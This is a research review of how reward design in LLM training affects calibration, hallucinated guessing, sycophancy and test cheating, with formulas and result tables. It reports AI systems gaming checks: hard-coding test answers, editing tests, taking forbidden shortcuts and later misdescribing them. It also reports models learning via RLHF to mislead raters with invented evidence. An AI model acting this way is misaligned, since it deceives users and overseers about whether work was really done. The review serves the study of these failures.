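The expected reward is therefore 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. With a KL penalty of β = 0.2, the best policy multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.4/0.2), or about 7.4, and outputs A 94.5% of the time.

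| Policy | Share of answers that are A | How often A is right | Accuracy of sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 70% | 58% |
| Best at β = 1 | 78% | 70% | 61% |
| Best at β = 0.2 | 94.5% | 70% | 68% |
| Best without penalty | 100% | 70% | 70% |

At β = 0.2, accuracy rises by ten points, but the model's confidence in A, measured from repeated samples, is about 25 points too high. Always saying A is the right choice for someone who wants a single answer, but the model's probabilities no longer show that the question is uncertain.

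The model could still write "70%" next to A without losing any reward, but a correctness reward gives it no reason to.

### What happens to confidence during RLVR

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO and tracked its confidence on AIME 2024. They report that average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so confidence became almost the same for every answer. Positive calibration error, their measure of overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on average across five mathematics benchmarks.

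The paper's other results are less clear. The ordinary calibration error (ECE) for the same kind of confidence fell from 0.311 to 0.248, because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. When the model stated its confidence in words, both measures of error fell. By the paper's definition, positive calibration error can't exceed ECE, so the reported values must come from a different formula. The confidence figures also look like per-token averages, since multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a long solution would give a number close to zero. Part of the rise in confidence may therefore reflect more uniform wording.

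Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of them from two-thirds of the training questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. RLVR lowered the ECE of the model's stated confidence from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA but raised it from 0.40 to 0.46 on six other datasets.

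After RLVR, the model claimed near-certainty on almost every answer, so its ECE equaled its error rate on both sets of tests. The base model's average confidence, estimated by adding its accuracy and ECE, was already about 93%. RLVR raised that figure by about seven points, so calibration improved only where accuracy rose by more than that. The RLVR model looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because its accuracy there, about 90%, happened to be close to its usual confidence.

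Three later papers also measured stated confidence before and after RLVR. They are *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The table gives ECE before and after training.

| Study | Model and training subject | Same subject | Other subjects |
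|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Damani and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 0.79 → 0.38 | 0.48 → 0.48 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.34 → 0.36 | 0.28 → 0.29 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.47 → 0.52 |
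| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.34 → 0.48 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, mathematics | 0.63 → 0.35 | 0.44 → 0.53 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.47 → 0.20 | 0.42 → 0.32 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, code | 0.42 → 0.18 | 0.47 → 0.34 |

In most runs, RLVR reduced calibration error on the subject it trained and left it unchanged or increased it elsewhere. The exceptions are the last two rows, where the "other" subject was code for the mathematics model and mathematics for the code model, and accuracy rose on both. RLVR therefore does not always worsen calibration. These models were badly overconfident before RLVR, and rewarding correctness did little to change that.

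### Adding a reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues' remedy is *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning and its answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

For an answer with a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

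$$2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the expected reward for an answer is highest, at *p*², when the stated confidence is accurate. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the reward also favors the answer most likely to be right. In the example with two answers, A has an expected reward of 0.49 with a stated confidence of 70% and 0.40 with 100%, while B has at most 0.09. Without a KL penalty, the best policy is to always answer A and state 70% confidence. This removes the overconfidence from the model's statements but doesn't restore variety, because answering B would still lower the expected reward.

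| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | ECE, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR also made the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, the AUROC was 0.50 after RLVR, no better than chance, and 0.69 after RLCR. On unfamiliar datasets, however, the RLCR model's ECE of 0.21 was still large, and its confidence in rival answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%.

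RLCR changes the prompt as well as the reward, so Damani and colleagues tested the two separately. When they asked the RLVR model for the same written analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on other datasets. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE was 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on the others. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

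A separate 7-billion-parameter classifier, trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right, reached an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on other datasets. The answers and their reasoning evidently contained enough information to estimate correctness much better than the model did.

### Why the scoring rule matters

Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but combining it with a correctness reward can make failure pay. With honest confidence, the expected reward is

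$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, minus a log penalty on stated confidence. Even when the stated confidence is accurate, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns −0.19 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0, so trying to answer correctly earns more only if the chance of success is above about 65%. A larger reward for correctness lowers this threshold but can't remove it, because the log penalty has no upper limit. The Brier penalty is never more than 1, so with it a correctness reward of 1 is enough to remove the threshold.

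Damani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small guessing task. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next one, but it could also answer −1, which was invalid. When trained with log loss, it answered −1 with 0% confidence nearly every time, so its accuracy was zero and its calibration was perfect. When trained with the Brier penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02.

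On HotpotQA, the log version did not collapse, perhaps because the model seldom tried a deliberately wrong answer and so had little chance to learn that doing so increased its reward. It reached an accuracy of 59.5% and an ECE of 0.07. But when Damani and colleagues used only the Brier penalty, with no reward for correctness, the model collapsed into empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

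Ma and colleagues argue that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward reduces accuracy because the gradients for the two aims point in opposite directions. Their proof assumes that the model is overconfident on average, that right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, and that the confidence attached to each answer is fixed. Under these assumptions, making right answers more common raises average confidence, while the calibration term pushes it down.

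The proof leaves out part of training's effect on calibration. Its calibration loss compares average confidence with average accuracy, but the gradient holds accuracy fixed even though the same training raises it. Suppose a model is right half the time, with 95% confidence in its right answers and 85% in its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 90%, 40 points above its accuracy. If training turns a tenth of all its answers from wrong to right, accuracy rises to 60% and average confidence to 91%, so the gap shrinks to 31 points.

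This holds generally when the loss is the squared gap. Let *c* be average confidence, *a* accuracy, *R* the correctness of an answer and φ its confidence. With a fixed target, the product of the two gradients is −2(*c* − *a*) Cov(*R*, φ), which is negative for an overconfident model. When we let the target move, it becomes

$$2(c - a)\big[\text{Var}(R) - \text{Cov}(R, \phi)\big]$$

This is never negative for an overconfident model, because φ lies between 0 and 1 and so can't differ more between right and wrong answers than *R* does. So under the proof's own assumptions, better accuracy doesn't conflict with calibration.

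Accuracy and calibration can conflict when the confidence is the answer's own probability, because training changes that probability directly. In the example with two answers, the update that raised accuracy by ten points raised confidence by about 25 points. Stated confidence avoids this problem, and under RLCR's expected reward, one policy can be best for both accuracy and calibration.

Experiments differ on how much accuracy RLCR loses in practice. In Damani and colleagues' main runs, its accuracy was within a point of RLVR's. In mathematics, Wang and colleagues found RLCR about one point more accurate, while Fan and colleagues found it 2.4 points less accurate. Lee and Lee found a loss of 0.6 points with Qwen3-8B and 7.4 points with a Llama model. Ma and colleagues report 56.5% accuracy for RLCR and 60.4% for GRPO, but their GRPO model scored only 57.4% when they asked it to state its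 confidence, so much of the difference may come from the prompt.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Even without a conflict in principle, a noisy calibration reward can interfere with learning to solve problems. Ma and colleagues' method, *decoupled calibration policy optimization* (DCPO), gives the tokens of the reasoning and answer an advantage based only on correctness. The tokens that state the confidence get their own advantage, based on the reward

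$$-\big|\,q - (0.5\,\bar z + 0.5\,z)\,\big|$$

where *z* is the correctness of the answer and $\bar z$ is the average correctness of the group of answers to the same question. The average makes the target less noisy, since one lucky answer to a hard question no longer calls for full confidence.

Across five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO reached an accuracy of 60.8% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.128. Without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

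However, the absolute difference is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model solves a question 70% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The target is 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. Stating 70% gives an average difference of 0.21, but stating 85% gives 0.15, so the model earns more reward by being overconfident. Using the squared difference would make 70% the best choice.

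Later comparisons are less favorable to DCPO. In mathematics, Fan and colleagues found an ECE of 0.217 for DCPO and 0.199 for plain GRPO. In Wang and colleagues' tests, DCPO had a lower error than RLCR in mathematics (0.122 against 0.145) but a slightly higher one on other subjects (0.324 against 0.312).

### Forecasts of chance outcomes

Some outcomes depend partly on chance, so even a perfect reasoner can't predict them with certainty. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability of such outcomes. The reward was the log of the probability the model had given to what happened. This is a proper scoring rule, so it should produce calibrated forecasts.

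The first test used 20 categories of question, each with its own randomly chosen rate of "yes" answers. A very simple model learned to choose a probability from 1% to 99% for each category. With PPO and with RLOO, it learned the true rates almost exactly, with an ECE of 0.005 or less. With GRPO, it chose 99% for every category with a true rate above one half and 1% for the others, which gave an ECE of 0.239.

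The cause was that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half the forecasts in a group are 60% and half are 80%. Both are ten points off, so the Brier score gives them the same expected reward. The table shows the advantage of the 80% forecast.

| Outcome | Chance | Advantage without division | Advantage with division |
|---|---|---|---|
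| The event happens | 70% | +0.06 | +1 |
| It doesn't happen | 30% | −0.14 | −1 |
| Average | | 0 | +0.4 |

The 80% forecast loses more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right, which exactly balances its better odds. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the loss and the gain equal, so training favors the more extreme forecast. By the same calculation, it would favor 90% over 80%, and so on up to the maximum. Bereket and Leskovec show that log loss produces a similar bias. Removing the division lowered GRPO's ECE to 0.002.

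They found the same effect in real biological data. Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity in a cell. The ECE was 0.292 with GRPO and no more than 0.040 with the other three methods, although accuracy was nearly the same for all four. They tested the GRPO model late in training, when its score on validation questions had been falling for a long time, so stopping earlier might have reduced the difference.

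Questions about future events have the same structure. All the forecasts in a group share one outcome, so neither sampling more of them nor using DCPO's group average would average out the luck in that outcome. Damani and colleagues didn't divide by the standard deviation in their RLCR runs, following work by Turtel and colleagues (2025) that trains models on the outcomes of real events.

This bias is specific to one algorithm used with one kind of task, and it doesn't explain the overconfidence in the example with answers A and B. In that example, a correctness reward favors certainty no matter which algorithm maximizes it.

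### Rewarding the probability of the right answer

Another approach drops the stated number and rewards the model for the probability it gives to the reference answer after reasoning. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of this reward and found that taking the logarithm of the probability made a large difference.

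Suppose the answer is A for 70% of similar questions and B for the rest. Rewarding the model with the probability it assigns to the correct answer gives an average reward of 0.7π(A) + 0.3π(B). This equals the expected reward for correctness, so it is also highest when the model always answers A. Rewarding the log-probability instead gives 0.7 log π(A) + 0.3 log π(B), which is highest when the model keeps the two answers at 70% and 30%, as in pretraining.

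The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, a set of competition math problems. "Greedy" accuracy is the accuracy when the model always chooses the most probable next token. Perplexity is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the reference answers, and a value of 2 is equivalent to choosing evenly between two options for each token.

| Reward | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity |
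|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 |
| Probability of the reference answer | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 |
| Log-probability of the reference answer | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 |

The model trained on log-probability was about as accurate as the others when it gave its best guess, but less accurate when it sampled. For example, if answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, a model that assigns them those probabilities is right 70% of the time with its best guess and 58% of the time when it samples. The model trained on correctness lost almost no accuracy when it sampled, because it had already concentrated its probability on its best guess. A second model and a second dataset gave the same pattern, with sampled accuracy 7 to 13 points lower under the log-probability reward.

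Low perplexity suggests that a model is rarely confidently wrong, but it doesn't measure calibration directly. Perplexity also depends on notation, because a model that assigns nearly all its probability to "0.5" will have high perplexity on "1/2", even though the two are equal. Kwiatkowski and colleagues didn't report expected calibration error (ECE).

The method is also limited on long answers. Training the Llama model on mathematical proofs shortened its reasoning from 474 tokens to 9, and the result was about the same as supervised fine-tuning.

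### Confidence that hardly varies

A reward for honest confidence can only reinforce confidence levels that the model states during training. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three models and found that fewer than 5% came with a confidence below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong. Low confidence levels therefore tend to stay rare, as rare correct answers do. After RLCR training, their model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

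CalibSFT uses supervised training to widen the range of confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each answer's target confidence is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If the model solves a question 40% of the time, the target is 70% for its right answers and 20% for its wrong ones. The training data contain equal numbers of answers for each target value. The model learns the target confidence for every answer but imitates the reasoning only of right answers.

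If the model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, this stage alone teaches it to write "70%" or "20%" at random. Because the model now samples a wider range of percentages, reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule can then move both numbers towards 40%.

*RL-ARC* asks the model for two numbers, its confidence in its reasoning (*c*<sub>r</sub>) and in its answer (*c*<sub>a</sub>). It starts from the RLCR reward and subtracts a multiple of (*c*<sub>a</sub> − *c*<sub>r</sub>)² from right answers and a multiple of *c*<sub>r</sub>² from wrong ones. Lee and Lee present this as a way to make the model take the quality of its reasoning into account, but the added penalties also lower the answer confidence that earns the most reward. If both multiples were 1, the best confidence to state for an answer with a 70% chance of being right would be 58%. This can reduce ECE wherever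 models remain overconfident, even if they are no better at recognizing their errors. With Qwen2.5-7B, ECE on other subjects fell from 0.20 to 0.16, but AUROC stayed at 0.54. With Qwen3-8B, AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69, so that model got slightly better at recognizing its errors.

CREDO, the method in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, avoids writing a number at all. It reserves two tokens, H and L, and takes the probability of H relative to the two together as the confidence:

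$$c = \frac{\pi(H)}{\pi(H) + \pi(L)}$$

This value is continuous, and training can adjust it directly by reducing its squared distance from a target, without having to sample a better number first. The target mixes the answer's correctness with the group's average, as in DCPO. CREDO also gives more weight to answers whose outcome was far from the model's confidence, such as confident mistakes.

Part of the benefit comes from averaging over all the numbers a model might write instead of sampling one. When Fan and colleagues did this with the GRPO model, its AUROC in mathematics rose from 0.775 to 0.864 without further training.

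The table compares each method with RLCR in the same study. The studies used different tests, so the rows can't be compared with one another.

| Method | ECE on the training subject: RLCR, new method | ECE on other subjects: RLCR, new method |
|---|---|---|
| CalibSFT followed by RLCR, Qwen3-8B | 0.145, 0.086 | 0.312, 0.182 |
| RL-ARC, Qwen3-8B | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| CREDO, Qwen3-8B (tested on mathematics) | 0.159, 0.094 | 0.170, 0.117 |

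CREDO's figure of 0.094 comes from a single run. The figures in its last column are for models trained on code. All three methods lowered the error outside the training subject, but it remained well above the 0.03 that RLCR reached on HotpotQA.

### Does reasoning help a model judge its answers?

A model that reasons in writing can find gaps and contradictions before it states its confidence. Damani and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that slow, self-questioning reasoning can improve calibration. They also cite Mei and colleagues (2025), who found that introspection can help but that deeper reasoning can also make models more overconfident.

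The RLCR model was somewhat better calibrated when it wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty than when it didn't. To test whether the analysis contained useful information, the researchers trained classifiers of three sizes to predict from the model's output whether its answer was correct. The analysis helped the two smaller classifiers, but the 7-billion-parameter one did about as well with solutions that had no analysis, apparently because it could find the same signs of error in the solution itself.

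In CREDO, removing the analysis barely affected calibration in mathematics, with ECE rising from 0.094 to 0.096, but accuracy fell from 75.3% to 70.9%. The model may not need to write about its uncertainty to give a good confidence estimate when training can adjust that estimate directly, though this comparison also comes from a single run.

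## Guessing, flattery and cheating as results of each reward

A model can estimate well how likely it is to be right and still answer questions it will probably get wrong, because most correctness rewards give no credit for "I don't know". Preference rewards can give a model credit for agreeing with the user. With either kind of reward, an output can also score well without doing what the user asked.

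### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds for any right-or-wrong grading and any beliefs about the correct answer.

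If a wrong answer costs *c*, the expected reward for answering becomes

$$p - c(1-p)$$

which is above zero only if *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 1, answering pays above 50% confidence, and with *c* = 3, it pays above 75%. Kalai and colleagues state the same rule the other way round, setting a threshold *t* and charging *t*/(1 − *t*) for a mistake. (They list a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

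In a hypothetical 100-question test, a model is certain of 50 answers, all of which are right. It has a 60% chance of being right on each of another 20 questions and a 20% chance on each of the last 30.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score, *c* = 0 | Score, *c* = 1 | Score, *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 | 36 | −28 |
| Answer above 50% confidence | 62 | 8 | 30 | 62 | 54 | 38 |
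| Answer above 75% confidence | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A different policy is best under each penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in each question's instructions, so that a single model can do well under all of them.

The same incentive operates within a single GRPO update. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, guessing right once, guessing wrong five times and saying "I don't know" twice. Under the plain reward, the lucky guess gets an advantage of 2.65 and every other attempt gets −0.38, so training discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. With a wrong-answer penalty of *c* = 1, the lucky guess gets 2.12, each wrong guess −0.71 and each "I don't know" +0.71. The penalty can work only if the model sometimes says "I don't know" during training.

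*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) reports that standard reinforcement learning could make models more than 80% less likely to decline to answer mathematics problems that have no answer, for example because information is missing. When such problems made up 10% of the training data, models regained much of their ability to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. A checker can reward "I don't know" if the answer key lists it as the right answer.

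Benchmarks also give developers a reason to want models that guess. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a rubric that may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing made-up facts.

### Guessing before and after preference training

Wrong guesses begin in pretraining, before either reward is applied. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model must make some mistakes about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They also cite theoretical work showing that, in many settings, a model that does more than repeat its training text must either sometimes write something invalid or leave out some valid possibilities.

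Preference training can increase or reduce guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, which would reward bluffing. But Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which RLHF and DPO reduced errors such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can prefer an honest "I don't know" to an answer they know is false, but if they don't know it is false, they will probably choose the answer that sounds better.

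A checker can identify wrong answers without relying on a rater's knowledge, so developers can set whatever penalty they like for them. The incentive to guess comes from giving wrong answers and abstentions the same score, not from checking answers against a key.

### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures guessing directly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, leaves out questions that had become too easy. It defines the "hallucination rate" as

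$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it doesn't get right. In the example above, the three policies would have rates of 100%, 21% and 0%.

| Model | Effort setting | Rate of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
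| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The figure for Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and those for Opus and for Carbon at high effort come from the firm's October 2026 article on Gemini 4 Carbon.

A model can have a high rate and still be right most of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the model must have answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is about 57% of the questions it didn't get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, 8%, so a low rate doesn't mean that a model knows much.

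We can't infer from these differences which kind of reward causes guessing, because the developers don't disclose how they mix rewards and training data. Training also can't explain all of the variation, since Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort, although the two figures come from different dates. Rates also change quickly between releases. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the older set of questions.

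The benchmark's net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, so it rewards answering when confidence is above 50%. A model trained for this score would guess less than one trained for accuracy, but still too often for a pharmacist to rely on.

### Why agreement earns a high preference reward

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces this tendency from the raters' choices to the trained policy.

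Suppose a user states a false belief and the base model agrees with it in a share *q* of its answers. In the notation used earlier, the best policy with a KL penalty changes the odds of agreement to

$$\frac{q^*}{1-q^*} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}$$

where each *m* is the average of exp(*r*/β) over the base model's answers of that kind. If the base model agrees 30% of the time, β is 0.1 and every agreeing answer scores 0.2 higher than every correcting one, the best policy agrees 76% of the time. If the correcting answers score 0.2 higher, it agrees only 5% of the time. Stronger optimization therefore doesn't favor flattery in itself. It magnifies whatever preference the reward model already has.

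That preference can be hard to see in average scores. Suppose all correcting answers score 0.5, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0.3 and the other 10% are charming enough to score 1.0. Correcting answers score higher on average, and at β = 1 the share of agreeing answers falls from 30% to 28%. At β = 0.1, however, the few charming answers dominate, and the share rises from 30% to 87%.

Whether the reward model scores agreement above correction depends on the raters. With unlimited data that fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward gap between an agreeing answer and a correcting one equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one. This average can favor correction even when raters favor agreement on most pairs, for example if they choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time on nine pairs and the correcting one 95% of the time on a tenth.

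To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or an unjustified "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a model generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased flattery on prompts where the reward model scored the endorsing answers higher, and reduced it on the rest.

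A PPO-trained version of the model was also more sycophantic than the SFT version, even though the reward favored correction on most prompts. The effects on the two groups of prompts need not cancel, because they depend on the size of the reward gaps and on how often the model agreed before training. For example, training can't amplify agreement with a mistake that the base model never endorses.

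Raters might favor agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters, flattery should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it.

An episode at OpenAI fits the conjecture. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, within days of release because it flattered users. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Those users were rating answers to their own prompts. The update also changed other things, so we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

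A checker with a correct answer key gives no reward for endorsing a false answer, whatever the user believes. But it doesn't protect against flattery on questions that have no answer key, such as whether a business plan is good.

### Does flattery damage calibration?

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to flatter. The model earned +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident wording. Its expected calibration error on 1,000 multiple-choice questions rose from 0.097 before training to 0.103 after. A difference this large would arise by chance about 38% of the time, so the experiment doesn't show the calibration collapse named in the paper's title.

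The test doesn't rule out harm either. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and 750 training steps with a KL penalty may not have changed it much. The test also used ordinary exam questions. A flattering model could be well calibrated on those but badly overconfident when a user suggests a wrong answer, which is where one would expect the damage.

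### When raters can't spot the error

Flattery wins approval by matching what someone already believes, but an answer can also win approval by making its errors hard to find. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving people a few minutes to judge whether a program, or an answer to a question about a long text, was correct. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but not at doing the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for the questions and 18% for the programs.

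Although nobody had asked them to deceive, the trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their faulty programs were also harder to read and more often passed the tests that the judges wrote. If a rater can't tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one, both earn the same reward, and training reinforces whichever the model can produce more easily. Giving raters more time or better tools should reduce the effect, since it depends on the errors they miss.

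### Passing a test without doing the task

A verifiable reward has the same gap wherever the test checks less than the developer intended. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts any list, and the checker tries only three lists. A program can pass by storing those three lists in sorted form and printing the matching one, even though it can't sort. An AI agent with fewer restrictions might change the tests or find the expected answers in a file.

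Such cheating grows fastest on hard tasks. Suppose a base model cheats in 1% of its attempts, and the cheat always passes. On an easy task that it solves honestly 20% of the time, cheats make up about 5% of the passing attempts. On a hard task that it solves honestly 0.1% of the time, they make up 91%. The filtered model keeps these proportions, so it would cheat in about 5% of its attempts on the easy task and 91% on the hard one. Preserving variety among the answers that pass is therefore useful only to the extent that the checker rejects cheats.

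In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for AI agents across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The cheating rates of the two Google models differ by a factor of almost eight, so these rates are weak evidence of a developer's methods in general. As with guessing, nobody outside the companies can link the rates to particular rewards. The cheating rates also don't match the guessing rates, since Astra cheated least here but guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer.

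Cheating rates also depend on what counts as cheating. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action if it breaks an explicit rule or goes outside the scope of the task. AISI uses a language model to look for such actions and treats the rates as lower bounds, because the language model may miss some. A model can stay within the rules and still work for the grader instead of the user. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. That is one commentator's impression, but it is compatible with Gray Swan's low figure.

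### What each failure does to trust

Guessing makes every answer less trustworthy, because the user can't tell which answers are guesses. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that people tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and to double-check right ones that sound hesitant. Repeating a question can expose a guess if the model's answers still vary. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. If training had narrowed the model to one wrong date, it would have given that date each time, and repeating the question would not have exposed the guess.

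Flattery makes a model's agreement less informative. Suppose a user's belief has a 60% chance of being true, and the model agrees with true beliefs 95% of the time. If it agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time, its agreement should raise the user's confidence to 83%. If it agrees with false beliefs 76% of the time, as in the example above, its agreement should raise the user's confidence to only 65%. Repeating the question doesn't expose the flattery, because the model may agree every time. A user can learn more by asking without revealing a belief, or by asking again while stating the opposite belief.

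Cheating undermines the test, which is often the user's main reason for trusting the work. In the hard task above, only 9% of the programs that pass can do the job. To detect the rest, someone has to read the program carefully or run new tests that the model hasn't seen. The model's own account isn't a reliable substitute. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests took forbidden shortcuts, and they called this wrong less than half the time when asked afterwards.

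## Training methods that keep answers varied

The easiest way to get more varied answers is to raise the sampling temperature, which needs no training. This makes unlikely tokens more likely, whether or not they are good choices. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 14 language models in *Sampling More, Getting Less* to find out why a higher temperature so often produces nonsense before it produces much variety.

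### Why a higher temperature isn't enough

Suppose five tokens could sensibly continue a story. The model gives one of them a probability of 90% and the other four 1% each, and it spreads the remaining 6% evenly over 600 tokens that would spoil the sentence. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the combined probability of the four rare sensible tokens from 4% to 8%, but it increases that of the bad tokens from 6% to 54%.

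Banayeeanzade and colleagues call this a failure of *shape calibration*. The model assigns too much probability to a few valid tokens, and a long tail of unlikely tokens has a large combined probability. A common remedy, top-*k* sampling, keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. In the example, *k* = 5 removes every bad token, so the temperature can then be raised without limit.

But top-*k* works only if the good tokens rank above the bad ones. When they don't, the model has failed at *order calibration*. To test order calibration, the researchers stopped a Qwen model partway through a story, tried many possible next tokens, let the model finish each version and had a judge model decide whether the result made sense. Good tokens turned up far down the ranking, mixed with bad ones. Larger models ranked the tokens only slightly better.

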